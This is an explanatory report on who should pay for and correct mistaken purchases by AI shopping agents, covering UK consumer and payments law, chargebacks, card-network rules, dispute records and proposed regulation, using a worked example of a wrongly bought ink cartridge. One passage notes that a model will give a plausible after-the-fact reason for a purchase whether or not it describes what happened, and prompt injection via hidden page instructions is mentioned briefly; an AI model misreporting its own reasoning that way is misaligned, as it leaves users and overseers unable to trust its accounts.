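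Adding a sentence to the order about what the ink is for could change the result. Under UK consumer law, goods must be fit for any particular purpose that the buyer tells the seller about beforehand, unless the buyer doesn't rely on the seller's judgement or it would be unreasonable to do so. If the agent tells the shop that the ink is for an X200 and the shop accepts the order, Ana has a claim against the shop. A deployer could have its agents include such details whenever the checkout allows it.

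### Should the deployer pay?

The best argument for making the deployer pay is that it can prevent the mistake most cheaply. It has Ana's request and can obtain the compatibility list, and one correction to its software protects every customer. It can also spread the cost across all purchases. If 1% of purchases are wrong and each wrong purchase loses the customer £30, full compensation costs an average of 30p per purchase, even if nobody returns anything. Having to pay this gives the deployer a reason to make fewer wrong purchases.

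Many people in the UK would agree. In a YouGov survey of 2,184 adults for the payments company GoCardless (2026), 44% said that the company providing the agent should put right a payment mistake, such as paying the wrong amount or the wrong business, while 22% would hold the payer accountable for having given permission. Respondents might be less generous to a customer whose agent paid the right shop for the wrong product.

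The strongest objection is that the deployer cannot easily tell a mistake from a change of mind. A customer who dislikes her new lamp could claim that the agent should have known she wanted a smaller one. If the deployer had to pay for every purchase that disappointed a customer, it would constantly ask for approval or refuse to buy anything that depends on taste. It should therefore be liable only for purchases that conflict with what the customer recorded. Under that rule, Ana would recover the £35 because she named her printer, but not the £6 for the bin bags, because her request could have meant either size.

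### Should the payment service provider pay?

A bank is easier for the customer to deal with. Ana already has an account at her bank, which is regulated, probably solvent and able to refund money by the next business day. She would not need to work out whether the model, the deployer's software or the shop's page caused the mistake. The bank could refund her first and recover the money from the responsible company later.

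The objection is that a bank cannot prevent such a mistake because it cannot detect it from the payment. Nothing about the £35 payment shows which printer Ana owns. If banks had to pay for these mistakes, they would have good reason to restrict agents or refuse their payments. According to The Paypers, the FCA already tells firms to weigh the liabilities that accepting agents' instructions could create. Freshfields suggests that financial institutions and agent developers should agree how to share the risk, but a bank may have no contract with the company behind Ana's agent.

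UK law has a partial model for refunding the customer first and recovering the money later. A payment initiation service provider is a regulated firm that starts payments from a customer's bank account. Under regulation 76, when someone makes an unauthorised payment through such a firm, the bank refunds the customer. If the firm is liable, it must compensate the bank immediately on request. A similar rule for shopping agents would give Ana a quick refund and leave the cost with the deployer. But regulation 76 covers only unauthorised payments, so the rule would have to be widened to include the ink. It also relies on the firm being regulated, and a deployer that only passes card tokens to shops may not be. If that deployer went out of business, the bank would be left with the loss.

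## Stopping, reversing and correcting a wrong purchase

Remediation means compensating the user for the purchase and any other losses, and repairing the agent so that it doesn't repeat the mistake. In Ana's case, the deployer would have to refund the £35 she spent on ink she can't use and also correct the software, because otherwise the agent will misread the next compatibility list too.

The CMA is more specific about fixing problems. It says a business whose agent is breaking consumer law, or may be, should act quickly, "for example by refining prompts or workflows", especially if the agent deals with many people or with vulnerable ones. It mentions compensation only when warning what may happen to a business that breaks the law. In one example, a shop's refund agent overlooks the shop's extended returns policy. The CMA tells the shop to refine the prompts and workflows but doesn't mention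 going back to the customers the agent wrongly refused, although the shop still owes them refunds.

Changing the workflow would be a stronger fix for the wrong ink purchase than changing the prompt, because the deployer could add a compatibility check that the model can't override.

### The wrong ink, from discovery to refund

Suppose the agent orders the ink on 2 March, the shop ships it the next day, and it arrives on 5 March. What Ana can recover depends mostly on when she notices the mistake.

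Her first step is to pause the agent. If she only complains to it that the cartridge doesn't fit, it may order a replacement from the same misread list. She can pause it in the app at any hour, and once she reports the fault, the deployer can suspend ink purchases for everyone. But any token the agent has already sent to a shop may still work.

On 2 March, Ana could still cancel before the shop packed and dispatched the order, which may take only an hour. *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026), by Chargeflow, which sells chargeback software to merchants, advises shops to send a confirmation with a cancel link as soon as an agent buys something, and to leave customers time to use it. But a confirmation for "1 ink cartridge, £35" looks fine to anyone who doesn't check the cartridge number, and if the agent also manages Ana's email, she may never see the confirmation.

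After delivery, the UK's Consumer Contracts Regulations 2013 give people who buy online 14 days to cancel most orders without a reason, so Ana has until 19 March. She then has 14 days to send the ink back, and the shop must refund her within 14 days of receiving it or of her proving that she posted it. The refund includes standard delivery, but she usually pays the return postage. This is her best option because nobody has to prove whose mistake it was, but she will miss the deadline if she doesn't open the packet until her old cartridge runs out in April. The shop may also deduct any value the ink lost through unnecessary handling, which for an unsealed cartridge could be most of the price. EU customers have the same 14 days. US federal law gives no general right to return an online purchase, so an American customer depends on the shop's policy.

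If Ana finds out on 10 April, she can still ask the shop for a refund. The shop may agree because it has a longer returns period or wants to keep her as a customer, but it probably owes her nothing unless the agent told it which printer the ink was for. Another AI agent may decide her request, since the CMA expects agents to be used for processing refunds.

Finally, Ana can ask her card issuer for a chargeback, in which the issuer takes the money back from the shop's bank under the card network's rules. She normally has 120 days, so until early July. The issuer picks a dispute category based on her claim. She can't honestly say the payment was unauthorised, because she allowed purchases up to £40. The closest other claim is that the goods were not as described, but the shop can answer that its listing described the cartridge correctly.

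In *Agentic commerce liability is still being written*, Suresh, head of agentic commerce at the payment processor Worldpay, says merchants can often win a dispute when a customer simply dislikes what an agent bought. But if there is no signed record of what the customer authorised, Suresh calls the dispute a "coin flip" and says issuers tend to side with the cardholder.

If Ana wins, an honest shop pays for the agent's mistake, and the dispute also counts against it. Visa monitors merchants whose disputes and fraud reports total at least 1,500 in a month and reach a set share of their sales, normally 1.5% in the United States and the UK's neighbouring EU markets. In an invented example from Chargeflow, 0.6% of a shop's ordinary orders lead to disputes. If agents placed a fifth of its orders and customers disputed 6% of those, the shop's overall rate would rise to 1.68%. Such a shop might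 well decide to block agents.

The deployer could avoid all this by paying Ana the £35 and any postage itself. If it refuses, she has six years to sue in England and Wales, though the log that would prove her case may be gone long before then. To close the case properly, the deployer also has to find out why the agent misread the list.

### Which payments can come back

Ana's mandate specifies a debit card. Had the agent paid another way, her last resort would have been different.

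| Payment method | Route back | Usual time limit | Would it help with the ink? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debit or credit card | Chargeback through the card issuer | 120 days | Perhaps, but the shop can contest it |
| Direct Debit | Refund from the payer's bank under the Direct Debit Guarantee | None | No, if the shop collected the right amount on the right date |
| Instant bank transfer | The payer's bank asks the recipient's bank to return the money | None, but success becomes less likely with time | Only if the shop agrees |
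| Stablecoin | None by default | Not applicable | Only if the shop sends the money back |

The Direct Debit Guarantee gives the customer a full and immediate refund when the business or the bank makes an error in the payment, such as collecting £53 instead of £35. It doesn't settle whether the customer received the right goods, and she must repay any refund she isn't entitled to when the business asks.

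Card networks could add rules for agents' mistakes to their existing dispute process, but instant transfers and stablecoins have no comparable process. Shops may prefer these payment methods because nobody can reverse the payment months later. A deployer that switches its agent from cards to stablecoins to save on fees also takes away the user's ability to request a chargeback, so it should tell the user before switching.

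### GoCardless's live test

GoCardless, which collects bank payments for businesses, argues that payments straight from a bank account suit agents better than cards. Its *Five lessons from testing agentic payments with the FCA* (2026) describes the company's part in AI Live Testing, a programme in which firms test AI in real conditions with the FCA's support and oversight. GoCardless joined in April 2026 as one of eight firms in the second group and was the only payment provider.

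The company built an agent that chats with a payer and sets up a Direct Debit, which the payer confirms at a GoCardless checkout inside the chat. In September it went live with Trussell, a charity that supports food banks. A donor could ask how Trussell would use the money, then set up a recurring donation. GoCardless describes this as the UK's first live account-to-account payment through an agent. It has since added one-off payments.

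GoCardless's first lesson was that the test validated its belief in bank payments, but it sells those payments and does not report how many payments, mistakes or refunds there were. A donation is also an easy case, because the donor confirms it and there is no product to deliver or get wrong. The other lessons are more informative about running an agent. GoCardless could not script the conversations in advance, so it refined the agent using real payments and had it guide people who went off topic back to donating. It also found that designers, lawyers and compliance staff had to work together from the first day, and that businesses were curious but wanted reassurance.

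In the fifth lesson, GoCardless concludes that no single firm or regulator can decide who is responsible for mistakes. It wants regulators, banks, payment networks, businesses and AI companies to agree on a shared framework. The FCA will publish its own evaluation of the group in the first quarter of 2027, which should be a better guide to how the tests went.

### What companies promise when an agent errs

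American Express has made the most generous offer so far. On 14 April 2026, as Fortune (2026) reported, it announced protection for erroneous purchases by registered AI agents. According to American Express' *The next generation of commerce*, the protection will cover the full charge and other reasonable costs that result directly from the error. It applies only to credit cards that American Express issues in the United States. The agent must have sent the company an authenticated purchase intent, which is a verified record of what the customer wanted. The customer must also start a return first, where possible.

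An error is a purchase that deviates from the recorded intent. Claims may fail "where purchase intent is subjective or non-verifiable (e.g. 'best' or 'really nice')". American Express can change the terms at any time, and it describes the whole promise as something for the future.

If Ana had an eligible card and agent, her five cases would probably come out as follows:

| Case | Would American Express cover it? |
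|---|---|
| A: £60 blender | Yes, if the recorded intent included her £40 limit |
| B: £35 wrong ink | Yes, if the recorded intent named her printer |
| C: £22 counterfeit toothbrush heads | No, because the agent ordered what she asked for; she could use the ordinary dispute process |
| D: £38 water filter | No, unless she had recorded a price condition that the purchase broke |
| E: £6 bin bags | Probably not, because nobody can verify which size "the usual" meant |

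Case B depends on when the software records Ana's intent. If it saves her request for "ink for my X200", the purchase deviates from it. If it saves the cartridge she approved on the confirmation screen, the agent bought exactly that, and she may have no claim. Asking Ana to approve each purchase could therefore remove her protection when she fails to spot the mistake.

Visa's rules put the risk of a wrong purchase on the customer. Visa released its framework for agent payments on 18 April 2026, according to *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026). Under the edition of 24 October, the cardholder is responsible for "any actions taken by an Agentic Payment Provider", Visa's term for a company that runs a registered agent (Chargeflow, *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026*, 2026). The provider must obtain the cardholder's consent, buy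 only within the cardholder's criteria and keep order confirmations available for at least 120 days. Visa can disqualify a provider from its programme. If the agent ignores one of Ana's criteria, its provider has broken Visa's rules, but Ana is still responsible for the purchase, at least under those rules, which can't remove a refund right that the law gives her.

Visa's rules include no dispute procedure for agents' mistakes, so these cases go through the ordinary dispute categories. Visa tells banks that payments made without a human present need new liability frameworks. Mastercard acknowledges that an agent's credentials can be valid while the purchase is "misaligned with intent". Its agent programme records what the buyer meant to buy, but Chargeflow found nothing published about how this applies to disputes. EMVCo, which maintains shared technical standards for card payments, published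 a draft framework in September that includes a common store for what consumers have approved, but the draft doesn't cover disputes or liability.

Users of ChatGPT Wallet keep their card's usual protections, including for defective goods. Myle notes in *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet for AI Agent Payments* that the launch materials do not fully address returns, refunds or agents' errors. Under the wallet's terms, according to Chargeflow, OpenAI may share its records of a purchase but does not decide or fund refunds or chargebacks unless the law requires it to. The user's approval covers only the merchant, items, amount and delivery details shown to her, and the wallet must ask again if a key detail changes. That would help Ana if the order changed after she approved it, but not if she approved the wrong cartridge.

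### The records a dispute needs

A chargeback usually turns on whether the customer authorised the payment and whether the shop sent what it sold. Neither question gets at a misread compatibility list. TinyFish's *When the first agent purchase gets disputed*, from a company that builds web agents, lists the missing evidence as what the user asked for, how the agent interpreted it, and why it chose one option over another. For the ink, a full record would have six parts:

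| Record | What it would show | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Ana asked for ink for an X200 | Deployer |
| Mandate | The agent could spend £35 without asking her | Deployer; the shop and payment companies may have parts |
| What the agent saw | The product page and compatibility list on 2 March | Deployer, if it saved a copy |
| Tool call | The cartridge number the agent submitted, and when | Deployer; the shop has the resulting order |
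| Guardrail decisions | Which checks ran, on what evidence, and what they returned | Deployer |
| Receipt | What the shop charged for | Ana and the shop |

The deployer therefore has most of the evidence for a claim against itself. Ana can ask for her personal data under UK data protection law, and the deployer normally has to provide it within a month, but she also needs assurance that nobody has edited it. Digital signatures made at the time of purchase can provide this for the mandate and the receipt. A saved copy of the product page is much better evidence than an explanation the model writes afterwards, because the model will give a plausible reason for buying the cartridge whether or not that reason describes what happened.

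Merchants also lose evidence when an agent places the order. Chargeflow points out that the device and internet address behind the order often belong to the agent's platform, so they don't help show that the cardholder was involved. The company is a founding member of a consortium drafting a common format for evidence about agents' purchases. A valid record in that format would show what happened but would not determine who pays.

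Keeping all these records puts privacy at risk, because a year of household orders can reveal a pregnancy, an illness or a partner moving out, and the messages around the orders reveal more. Data protection law requires the deployer to keep only the data it needs, and only for as long as it needs it. But the relevant deadlines range from 120 days for a typical chargeback, through 13 months for reporting an unauthorised payment in the UK, to six years for suing in England and Wales. One reasonable compromise would be to keep the full record for 13 months, and after that only the instruction for each order, the mandate and the receipt.

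The deployer should also share only what the dispute requires. The ink shop needs to see the line that names the X200, but not Ana's message about hard water. Verifiable Intent, the standard Mastercard developed with Google, allows this kind of selective disclosure, according to Chargeflow.

### One fault, many customers

*Agentic AI and consumers* warns that an agent can repeat an error across thousands of interactions very quickly. In the earlier example, a misread compatibility list caused 30 wrong ink orders a day, and after five days 150 customers had paid for useless ink. Once Ana reports that her cartridge is wrong, the deployer can search its log for the other 149.

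It should search for the cause as well as the product, because an agent that misreads compatibility tables for ink may do the same with vacuum cleaner bags. The first messages should go to customers whose orders the shop has not yet sent, and the next to those still within the 14-day cancellation period.

The deployer should refund the rest without waiting for them to complain. At £35 each, the 150 cartridges cost £5,250. If only one customer in five complained and the deployer refunded only those, it would pay £1,050, and the other 120 customers would lose £4,200 in total, even though the deployer knew about the loss. Before paying, it should check which customers the shop has already refunded, so that it doesn't refund anyone twice.

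A deployer can also limit the damage before anyone has diagnosed the fault. Members of the AI Consortium, which the Bank of England and the FCA co-chair, suggested predefined circuit breakers for some higher-risk uses of AI. These controls halt a system when something crosses a set threshold. For Ana's agent, software might suspend ink purchases after five customers return the same cartridge in a day. The *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) also record concerns that suppliers change their models at short notice, and that failures can spread across firms even when they use different models. For instance, two deployers with different models might both buy the wrong ink if they relied on the same faulty product feed.

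Before the agent buys ink again, the deployer has to test the repair, preferably on new orders for other printers. Replaying the 150 failed orders is not enough, because a prompt such as "never buy this cartridge for an X200" could fix all of them and leave the agent misreading other lists. Suppose the fault had spoiled 5% of ink orders. If the repair changed nothing, 60 new test orders would all succeed less than 5% of the time, so 60 correct results are fairly good evidence of an improvement. To show with the same confidence that the error rate is below 1%, the deployer would need about 300 correct results in a row. It should also rerun some ordinary purchases, since a new prompt can change how the agent chooses other things. For the first week after restarting, it could ask customers to approve every ink order.

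The Paypers reports that the FCA expects financial firms to maintain fallback options for their AI systems. Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) says consumers should also understand what they can still do if something goes wrong. As a fallback, Ana's agent could simply fill the basket and leave the purchase to her.

### Reporting failures and near-misses

If the deployer fixes the fault without reporting it, other companies may repeat it. In 2024 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, argued that the UK lacked an effective system for reporting AI incidents. The think tank wanted one that would help the government coordinate its response to major incidents, investigate their causes and spot early signs of larger harms.

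The FCA now plans something similar for the firms it regulates. Its rules already require firms to report major incidents, and in a speech on 19 October it said this reporting "must extend to significant AI failures and near-misses", as Curvestone's *What is the Mills Review* reports. Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, called near-miss reporting for agentic AI a regulatory priority and an emerging national security priority.

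"Near-miss" is hard to define for a purchasing agent. A guardrail that blocks the purchase of one wrong cartridge has worked as intended, and in the earlier example a single check raised 288 flags a day, most of them false alarms. Reporting every flag would overwhelm the regulator. A more useful threshold would cover failures that caused no harm only because of luck. For example, suppose a software update disables the £40 check for every user, and an engineer notices an hour later, before any agent has tried to spend more. No customer has lost money, but other deployers that use the same software would want to know about the failure.

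The FCA's plan would also miss many faults in household shopping. Ana's bank would have to report a serious failure in its own AI, but the company behind her agent may not be a regulated financial firm. In its guidance, the CMA tells such a company to correct its agent quickly but does not ask it to report the fault to anyone.

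## Whether these safeguards should be legal conditions of deployment

A company can offer an ordinary shopping agent in the UK, the EU or the United States without first proving that its staff check purchases, that its guardrails work or that it can refund mistakes. Consumer law applies once the agent is in use, and a company that treats customers badly may be held liable later. A binding condition would require the company to put the safeguard in place before launch and maintain it. Failing to do so would break the law even if no customer had lost anything.

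### Four premises and a missing one

The case for binding conditions has four premises:

1. Agents' mistakes cost people money.
2. Users can't judge an agent's safety in advance.
3. Liability after the event is too uncertain or too slow to protect them.
4. The safeguards reduce harm at an acceptable cost.

Agents' mistakes cost money, but probably not much for most users. If Ana's agent makes five purchases a month, 1% of them are wrong and each wrong one loses her £30, she loses £18 a year. People also buy the wrong ink by themselves, and if Ana would have lost £18 a year anyway, the agent has left her no worse off. Nobody knows how often agents make mistakes in everyday use, or whether they make more than their users do, so we can't yet conclude that agents increase people's losses. That conclusion is more convincing for faults that no single shopper could cause, such as the misread list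 that spoiled 150 ink orders in five days.

In its statement on the launch of Muse, the CMA (2026) supports the second premise, saying that suppliers will always know far more than their customers about an agent's limitations and risks. But people buy many things they can't judge beforehand and learn from experience, and the CMA suggests that some users may want to start slowly. Starting slowly would teach Ana about frequent, obvious errors but not rare or subtle ones. An agent that gets 5% of orders wrong has a 36% chance of completing her first 20 without a mistake, and she may never notice that she overpaid for a filter.

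Professional testers could find out more if companies let them. Media Drum World's *Meta's Muse AI shopper* (2026), citing WIRED, reports that Meta declined the FCA's suggestion to test Muse in the regulator's sandbox, a controlled setting for testing new products. The FCA's head of innovation said that such tests take weeks or months to plan and that Meta had told the regulator of its plans only the month before. Still, if the problem is that users lack information, a duty to publish test results might be enough.

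Muse also shows how uncertain liability can be. El Balad's *ميتا تتحمل مسؤولية قانونية أكبر عن أخطاء وكيل الذكاء الاصطناعي «ميوز»* reports Politico's comparison of Muse's US and UK terms. In the United States, Meta generally caps its liability at $250 and, as far as the law allows, excludes losses from the agent's mistaken or unauthorised actions. The UK terms have no cap and require Meta to use reasonable skill and care, but no court has yet applied that standard to an AI agent.

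Opponents of binding conditions can reply that the law should make liability clearer instead. Clearer liability works for large losses, but few people will pursue £35 even when the law is clearly on their side. If only a fifth of the 150 ink customers claimed, the deployer would pay £1,050, so it would lose money by spending £3,000 to prevent the customers' total loss of £5,250.

Safeguards differ in how much they cost and how much they limit the agent, and their cost per purchase depends on the deployer's size. A price rule in code costs almost nothing, whereas the strictest defences against prompt injection make agents noticeably less capable. Suppose a guardrail costs £20,000 a year to test and maintain and prevents 72% of losses, or about 22p per purchase at Ana's rates. For a deployer with 10,000 purchases a day, the guardrail costs about half a penny per purchase. For one with 1,000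 a month, it costs £1.67, far more than the 22p it saves. Applying the same condition to both could drive out the small company and benefit the large one.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion follows only if companies would not provide the safeguards without a law. Lewis Silkin cites a survey in which 60% of consumers said they would stop using an AI shopping agent after one mistake, which gives companies a reason to prevent the mistakes that customers notice. Most purchasing agents already ask for approval before every purchase. This also benefits the company because, as Media Drum World points out, a customer who approves a wrong order may find it harder to blame the agent. Refunds, however, cost the company money, and few companies have promised them for agents' errors. The case for a legal condition is therefore stronger for refunds than for approval.

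### Existing duties, prescribed controls or clear liability

The FCA prefers to apply financial firms' existing duties. Its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told the Treasury Committee on 13 October that the FCA was not asking for new powers over AI and would first make full use of those it had. The FCA had earlier told the Prime Minister that it would avoid additional AI regulations. Supporters of this approach argue that a duty to avoid foreseeable harm applies to any technology, so it won't become outdated when agents change. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* reports that firms strongly favour this approach over new AI-specific regimes. A commentary by the technology trade body techUK, also titled *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan*, says the main difficulty, particularly for small firms, is finding and applying the existing rules.

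Firms' preferences are weak evidence that consumers are well protected. Computer Weekly's *More finance firms join FCA's AI testing initiative* reports that MPs on the committee had accused financial regulators of exposing the public to potentially serious harm through a "wait-and-see" approach. Breeden rejected that description of the Bank of England, but Pinsent Masons also quotes her as saying that "more sophisticated governance and accountability frameworks may be needed".

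Parliament could instead prescribe controls or rights, for example by letting every user pause an agent, cap its spending, reverse a purchase and contest a charge. Some officials lean towards this approach. The law firm Burges Salmon notes that the Bank of England has raised the possibility of a framework designed for autonomous agents and the need for kill switches to protect markets. The CMA already expects users to be able to control an agent easily.

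People who favour such rights can point out that a regulator can quickly check whether a pause button works, and that Ana could use it without proving carelessness. A pause would stop repeated ink orders, a cap would stop the blender purchase, and a right to contest could give her access to the deployer's log. A right to reverse purchases would have to specify who pays, because an honest shop shouldn't bear the cost of an agent's mistake. These rights are also likely to stay useful longer than rules that require particular techniques. A law that required deployers to screen pages for hidden instructions would commit them to a method that often misses attacks.

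With clear liability, the law would decide which company pays for each kind of mistake and let that company choose how to prevent it. If the deployer had to refund every order that contradicted the customer's recorded request, it would add a compatibility check whenever the check cost less than the refunds it prevented. This approach gives companies the most freedom, but it fails if customers don't claim, the deployer can't pay or only the deployer has the evidence. The law would therefore still need to require some safeguards, such as keeping records and answering claims by a deadline.

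### Rules made for human buyers

Writing for the Center for Data Innovation, an American think tank, Clemens argues in *Agentic Commerce is Coming* that rules meant for humans will slow agents down. Regulation E, the US rule on electronic payments, allows a consumer to authorise a payment by "card, code, or other means", which presumably includes sharing login details with an agent. But it has no clear procedure for cases where an agent orders the wrong item or pays a price that a person would have recognised as a typing error. Clemens expects businesses to build this uncertainty into their prices and products, and costly workarounds to become standard. He wants the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to clarify that people who authorise agents do not give up all their rights to have errors corrected.

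Clemens overstates his case when he says that consumers would lose dispute rights they have in every other electronic transaction, since Regulation E does not entitle someone to a refund if she orders the wrong ink herself. His argument counts against rules that require a human act, such as pressing a button, to confirm what the buyer authorised. It does not count against binding rules in general, because his main proposal for consumers would strengthen one.

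### Proposals in the UK

Mills makes a similar distinction in recommendation 5 of the review for the FCA, asking the regulator to consider leading work on a trusted framework for AI agents in financial services. The framework's principles would build on existing rules without creating a new regime. The FCA would set minimum conditions for agents, including valid instructions, a link to an identity, and mandates that others can verify and users can revoke. It would also clarify liability and define how firms should prove that their controls work. The other three actions are to make data, identity and payment systems work together, coordinate with regulators in the UK and abroad, and work with the government on digital identity.

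The review gives four options for developing the standards:

| Option | How it would work | Main advantage or difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Trusted agent protocol | Firms follow a common protocol when they build agents | Viable alone or alongside option 2 |
| 2. Open Finance standards (recommended) | An industry committee, with input from regulators, sets standards for agents that use Open Finance data | Covers more than payments, but may arrive after agents are in wide use |
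| 3. International protocol | The FCA works on principles with international standard-setters | Helps agents operate across borders |
| 4. Cross-economy protocol | Several UK regulators develop one protocol together | Potentially vast benefits, but perhaps beyond the FCA's powers or capacity |

Open Finance would extend the data sharing of open banking to products such as savings and insurance. Option 2 therefore suits an agent that moves someone's savings better than it suits Ana's agent. If her agent pays with a card token and never reads her financial data, the standards might not cover it. Option 4 fits household shopping better, although it is the hardest to implement.

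HM Treasury consulted on payments law from 14 July to 6 October 2026. It acknowledged that the current regulations predate modern AI and "may not fully facilitate" agents, and asked whether the rules on authentication, consent and liability need to change. The government expects to keep the boundary of regulation and the key definitions in legislation, and may keep important consumer rights there too. The FCA could take over more of the detailed rules and then update them faster, but a right to a refund would be more secure in legislation.

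A less prominent proposal in the consultation could help Ana more. The government intends to create a right of access for variable recurring payments, which are repeated bank payments of differing amounts. One possible version would require a bank to let a regulated payment initiation firm lodge a mandate for a series of payments. If Ana's £40 and £100 limits were in a mandate held by her bank, the bank could not justify paying for the £60 blender. The deployer would need to become a regulated payment initiation firm or work with one.

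In a recent trial in the FCA's sandbox, an agent bought nine mini pizzas from Papa John's under a similar arrangement, using a mandate agreed with Lloyds Bank that limited each payment and the monthly total. According to Media Drum World, the payment firm TrueLayer said that no AI agent had previously paid a British shop for a genuine order. The trial shows that a bank can apply such limits, but one order is little evidence of how often agents buy the wrong thing.

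The government's Adoption Plan contains ten independent recommendations for AI in finance. GoCardless' *The government has a clear action plan for agentic commerce* (2026) says the plan calls for a "trust framework" covering liability, ways to identify agents, and authentication between machines. The government has since changed, but techUK expects the work to continue.

The FCA is taking forward six of the Mills Review's seven recommendations. On 19 October, Rusu (2026), in *Building the future of finance in the age of AI*, announced that the FCA would develop a framework for agentic finance with industry, other regulators and leading AI companies. According to The Paypers, the framework will cover agent identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution. Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, reports that in November the FCA added plans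 for an Agentic Policy Sprint, which will bring together firms, policymakers and technology providers. The FCA is reluctant to add AI regulations, so the framework seems more likely to explain existing duties than to create new ones.

Other jurisdictions have few binding rules specific to agents' purchases. The EU's provisional Payment Services Regulation concentrates on fraud, and the AI Act's high-risk rules don't cover ordinary shopping. The Treasury asked which of the EU's payment reforms the UK should adopt. In the United States, the CFPB sought comments in August 2025 on who may act as a consumer's "representative" in obtaining financial data. Clemens considers the answer important for agents. Writing before April 2026, Clemens found no proposal from the executive branch or Congress to update the rules for agentic commerce. Singapore's framework recommends human approval before payments,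 but it is voluntary.

### Who should carry each duty

When several companies contribute to a mistake, each can blame the others. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. The system builder, which turns the model into an agent, may be a separate company from the deployer. In case B, the model may have misread the compatibility list after the system builder's software removed half of the list's columns. The deployer may also have turned off a check to save money, and the payment firm paid without knowing which printer Ana owned.

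A sensible division gives each duty to the company that can carry it out:

| Duty | Company | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose known weaknesses and warn before changing the model | Model provider | It learns of both first |
| Supply working logs, stop controls and places to add checks | System builder | Nobody else can easily add them later |
| Test the whole agent, review purchases and refund mistakes | Deployer | It has Ana's request and deals with her |
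| Enforce payment limits and block a withdrawn mandate | Payment firm | It controls the money |

Ana should only have to deal with the deployer, which could then recover the cost from whichever supplier caused the mistake. Mills takes a similar view of financial firms, which remain accountable even when they cannot control parts of a model's behaviour.

Contracts can settle much of the rest. Legal 500 recommends agreeing which actions an agent may take, which updates need approval (such as removing a confirmation step), what records each company can see, who can suspend a feature and who pays for errors. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* describes the point at which an agent pauses for approval as a design choice, and says it matters whether the developer, the deployer or the user makes it. A small deployer may have little power to negotiate with a large model provider, so the law itself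 might have to require the provider to warn of model changes.

### Companies outside financial regulation

According to Albu, activities that may require FCA authorisation include payment services, financial promotions, credit broking and financial advice. An agent that arranges a loan for a purchase would probably need authorisation, but one that only passes a card token to a shop might not. Meta is not giving Muse access to UK bank accounts for now. According to Cyprus Mail's *UK financial watchdog warns tech firms over AI agents offering financial services* (2026), the company wants to connect it to banking services later, after speaking to regulators and obtaining any necessary licences.

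If Ana's deployer is outside financial regulation, the FCA's Consumer Duty doesn't apply to it, and she probably can't take her complaint to the free Financial Ombudsman Service. Many users may not realise this. The Paypers reported that only 40% of consumers knew they had no recourse after acting on financial advice from general-purpose AI tools. According to GoCardless' *AI Adoption Plan* (2026), the Adoption Plan calls for the FCA to review the guidance such tools give and for industry to show consistently whether a service is regulated.

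Parliament sets the boundary of financial regulation, so the FCA can't extend it on its own. Rathi told MPs that the boundary may eventually have to move for AI and advice, but that this was a question for society and Parliament. Mills mentions the Designated Activities Regime, which allows rules for a particular activity without requiring full authorisation. The UK can also supervise suppliers that are critical to the financial system. It designated Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft, Google Cloud and Oracle on 10 July, and the Adoption Plan also calls for an assessment of critical AI providers, according to techUK. But that regime is meant to protect the financial system from large failures, so it wouldn't protect Ana from a £35 mistake.

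For household shopping, consumer law is a better place for binding conditions than financial regulation. It already covers Meta, a small start-up and a bank, whichever payment method they use, and the CMA can fine companies that break it. Financial regulators could then concentrate on the payment itself and on agents that give advice, borrow or invest.

### Two rules compared

Suppose that one possible law requires a person to approve every purchase, while another requires a tested guardrail and a refund route.

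Under the approval rule, Ana would spend about five minutes a month checking her five purchases, which is about £1 of her time. She would probably refuse the blender and choose the right bin bags. She would probably also approve the wrong ink and the overpriced filter, unless the screen showed her the compatibility list and other shops' prices. Under the other rule, software could make those two comparisons and ask her only about doubtful orders. If the wrong ink still got through, the deployer would owe her £35 because she had named her printer. The counterfeit toothbrush heads would go undetected under either rule.

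The difference is larger for a business. Suppose a chain of dental clinics uses a procurement agent to place 2,000 orders a month for gloves and cleaning products. One order in 100 is wrong, and each wrong order costs £150. An employee paid £15 an hour takes two minutes to check an order. She notices half the errors when she has to approve every order, but 80% when she sees only the orders that software flags. The software flags 90% of wrong orders and 2% of correct ones.

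| Each month | Approve every order | Check flagged orders |
|---|---|---|
| Orders the employee checks | 2,000 | 58 |
| Cost of her time | £1,000 | £29 |
| Wrong orders stopped | 10 of 20 | About 14 of 20 |
| Losses prevented | £1,500 | £2,160 |

On these invented figures, the guardrail is the better choice if it costs less than about £1,600 a month. If the employee noticed 80% of errors even when approving everything, this limit would fall to about £700.

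The refund route fits the clinics less well because the chain is the deployer and would owe the refund to itself. The chain also lacks a consumer's 14-day right to cancel, though it can negotiate refunds with its software supplier instead. There is also less reason for the law to require a guardrail when the company risks only its own money.

Other rules may still require evidence that a person was in control. Clemens says procurement requirements in health care, food and finance assume that a human authorised each transaction. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also requires executives of American public companies to certify their internal controls, and it is unclear whether an agent's settings would count as one. Regulators could resolve this by specifying which logs and tests they will accept.

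The approval rule has a clear advantage in that a regulator can easily check whether a deployer has complied. Under the second rule, "tested" could mean almost anything, and a deployer could pass by testing its agent only on reorders of toilet paper. The rule would need to require test orders like the wrong ink, where the price and the shop look fine, as well as an independent assessor and new tests whenever the deployer changed the model. techUK describes a voluntary scheme, proposed in the Adoption Plan, under which qualified assessors would check AI providers against agreed standards. A similar scheme could work for shopping agents.

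Some purchases should need approval under either rule, because a refund process only helps if the deployer can afford the refund. A start-up could refund Ana's £35 ink, but perhaps not a $30,000 speaking slot in Davos.
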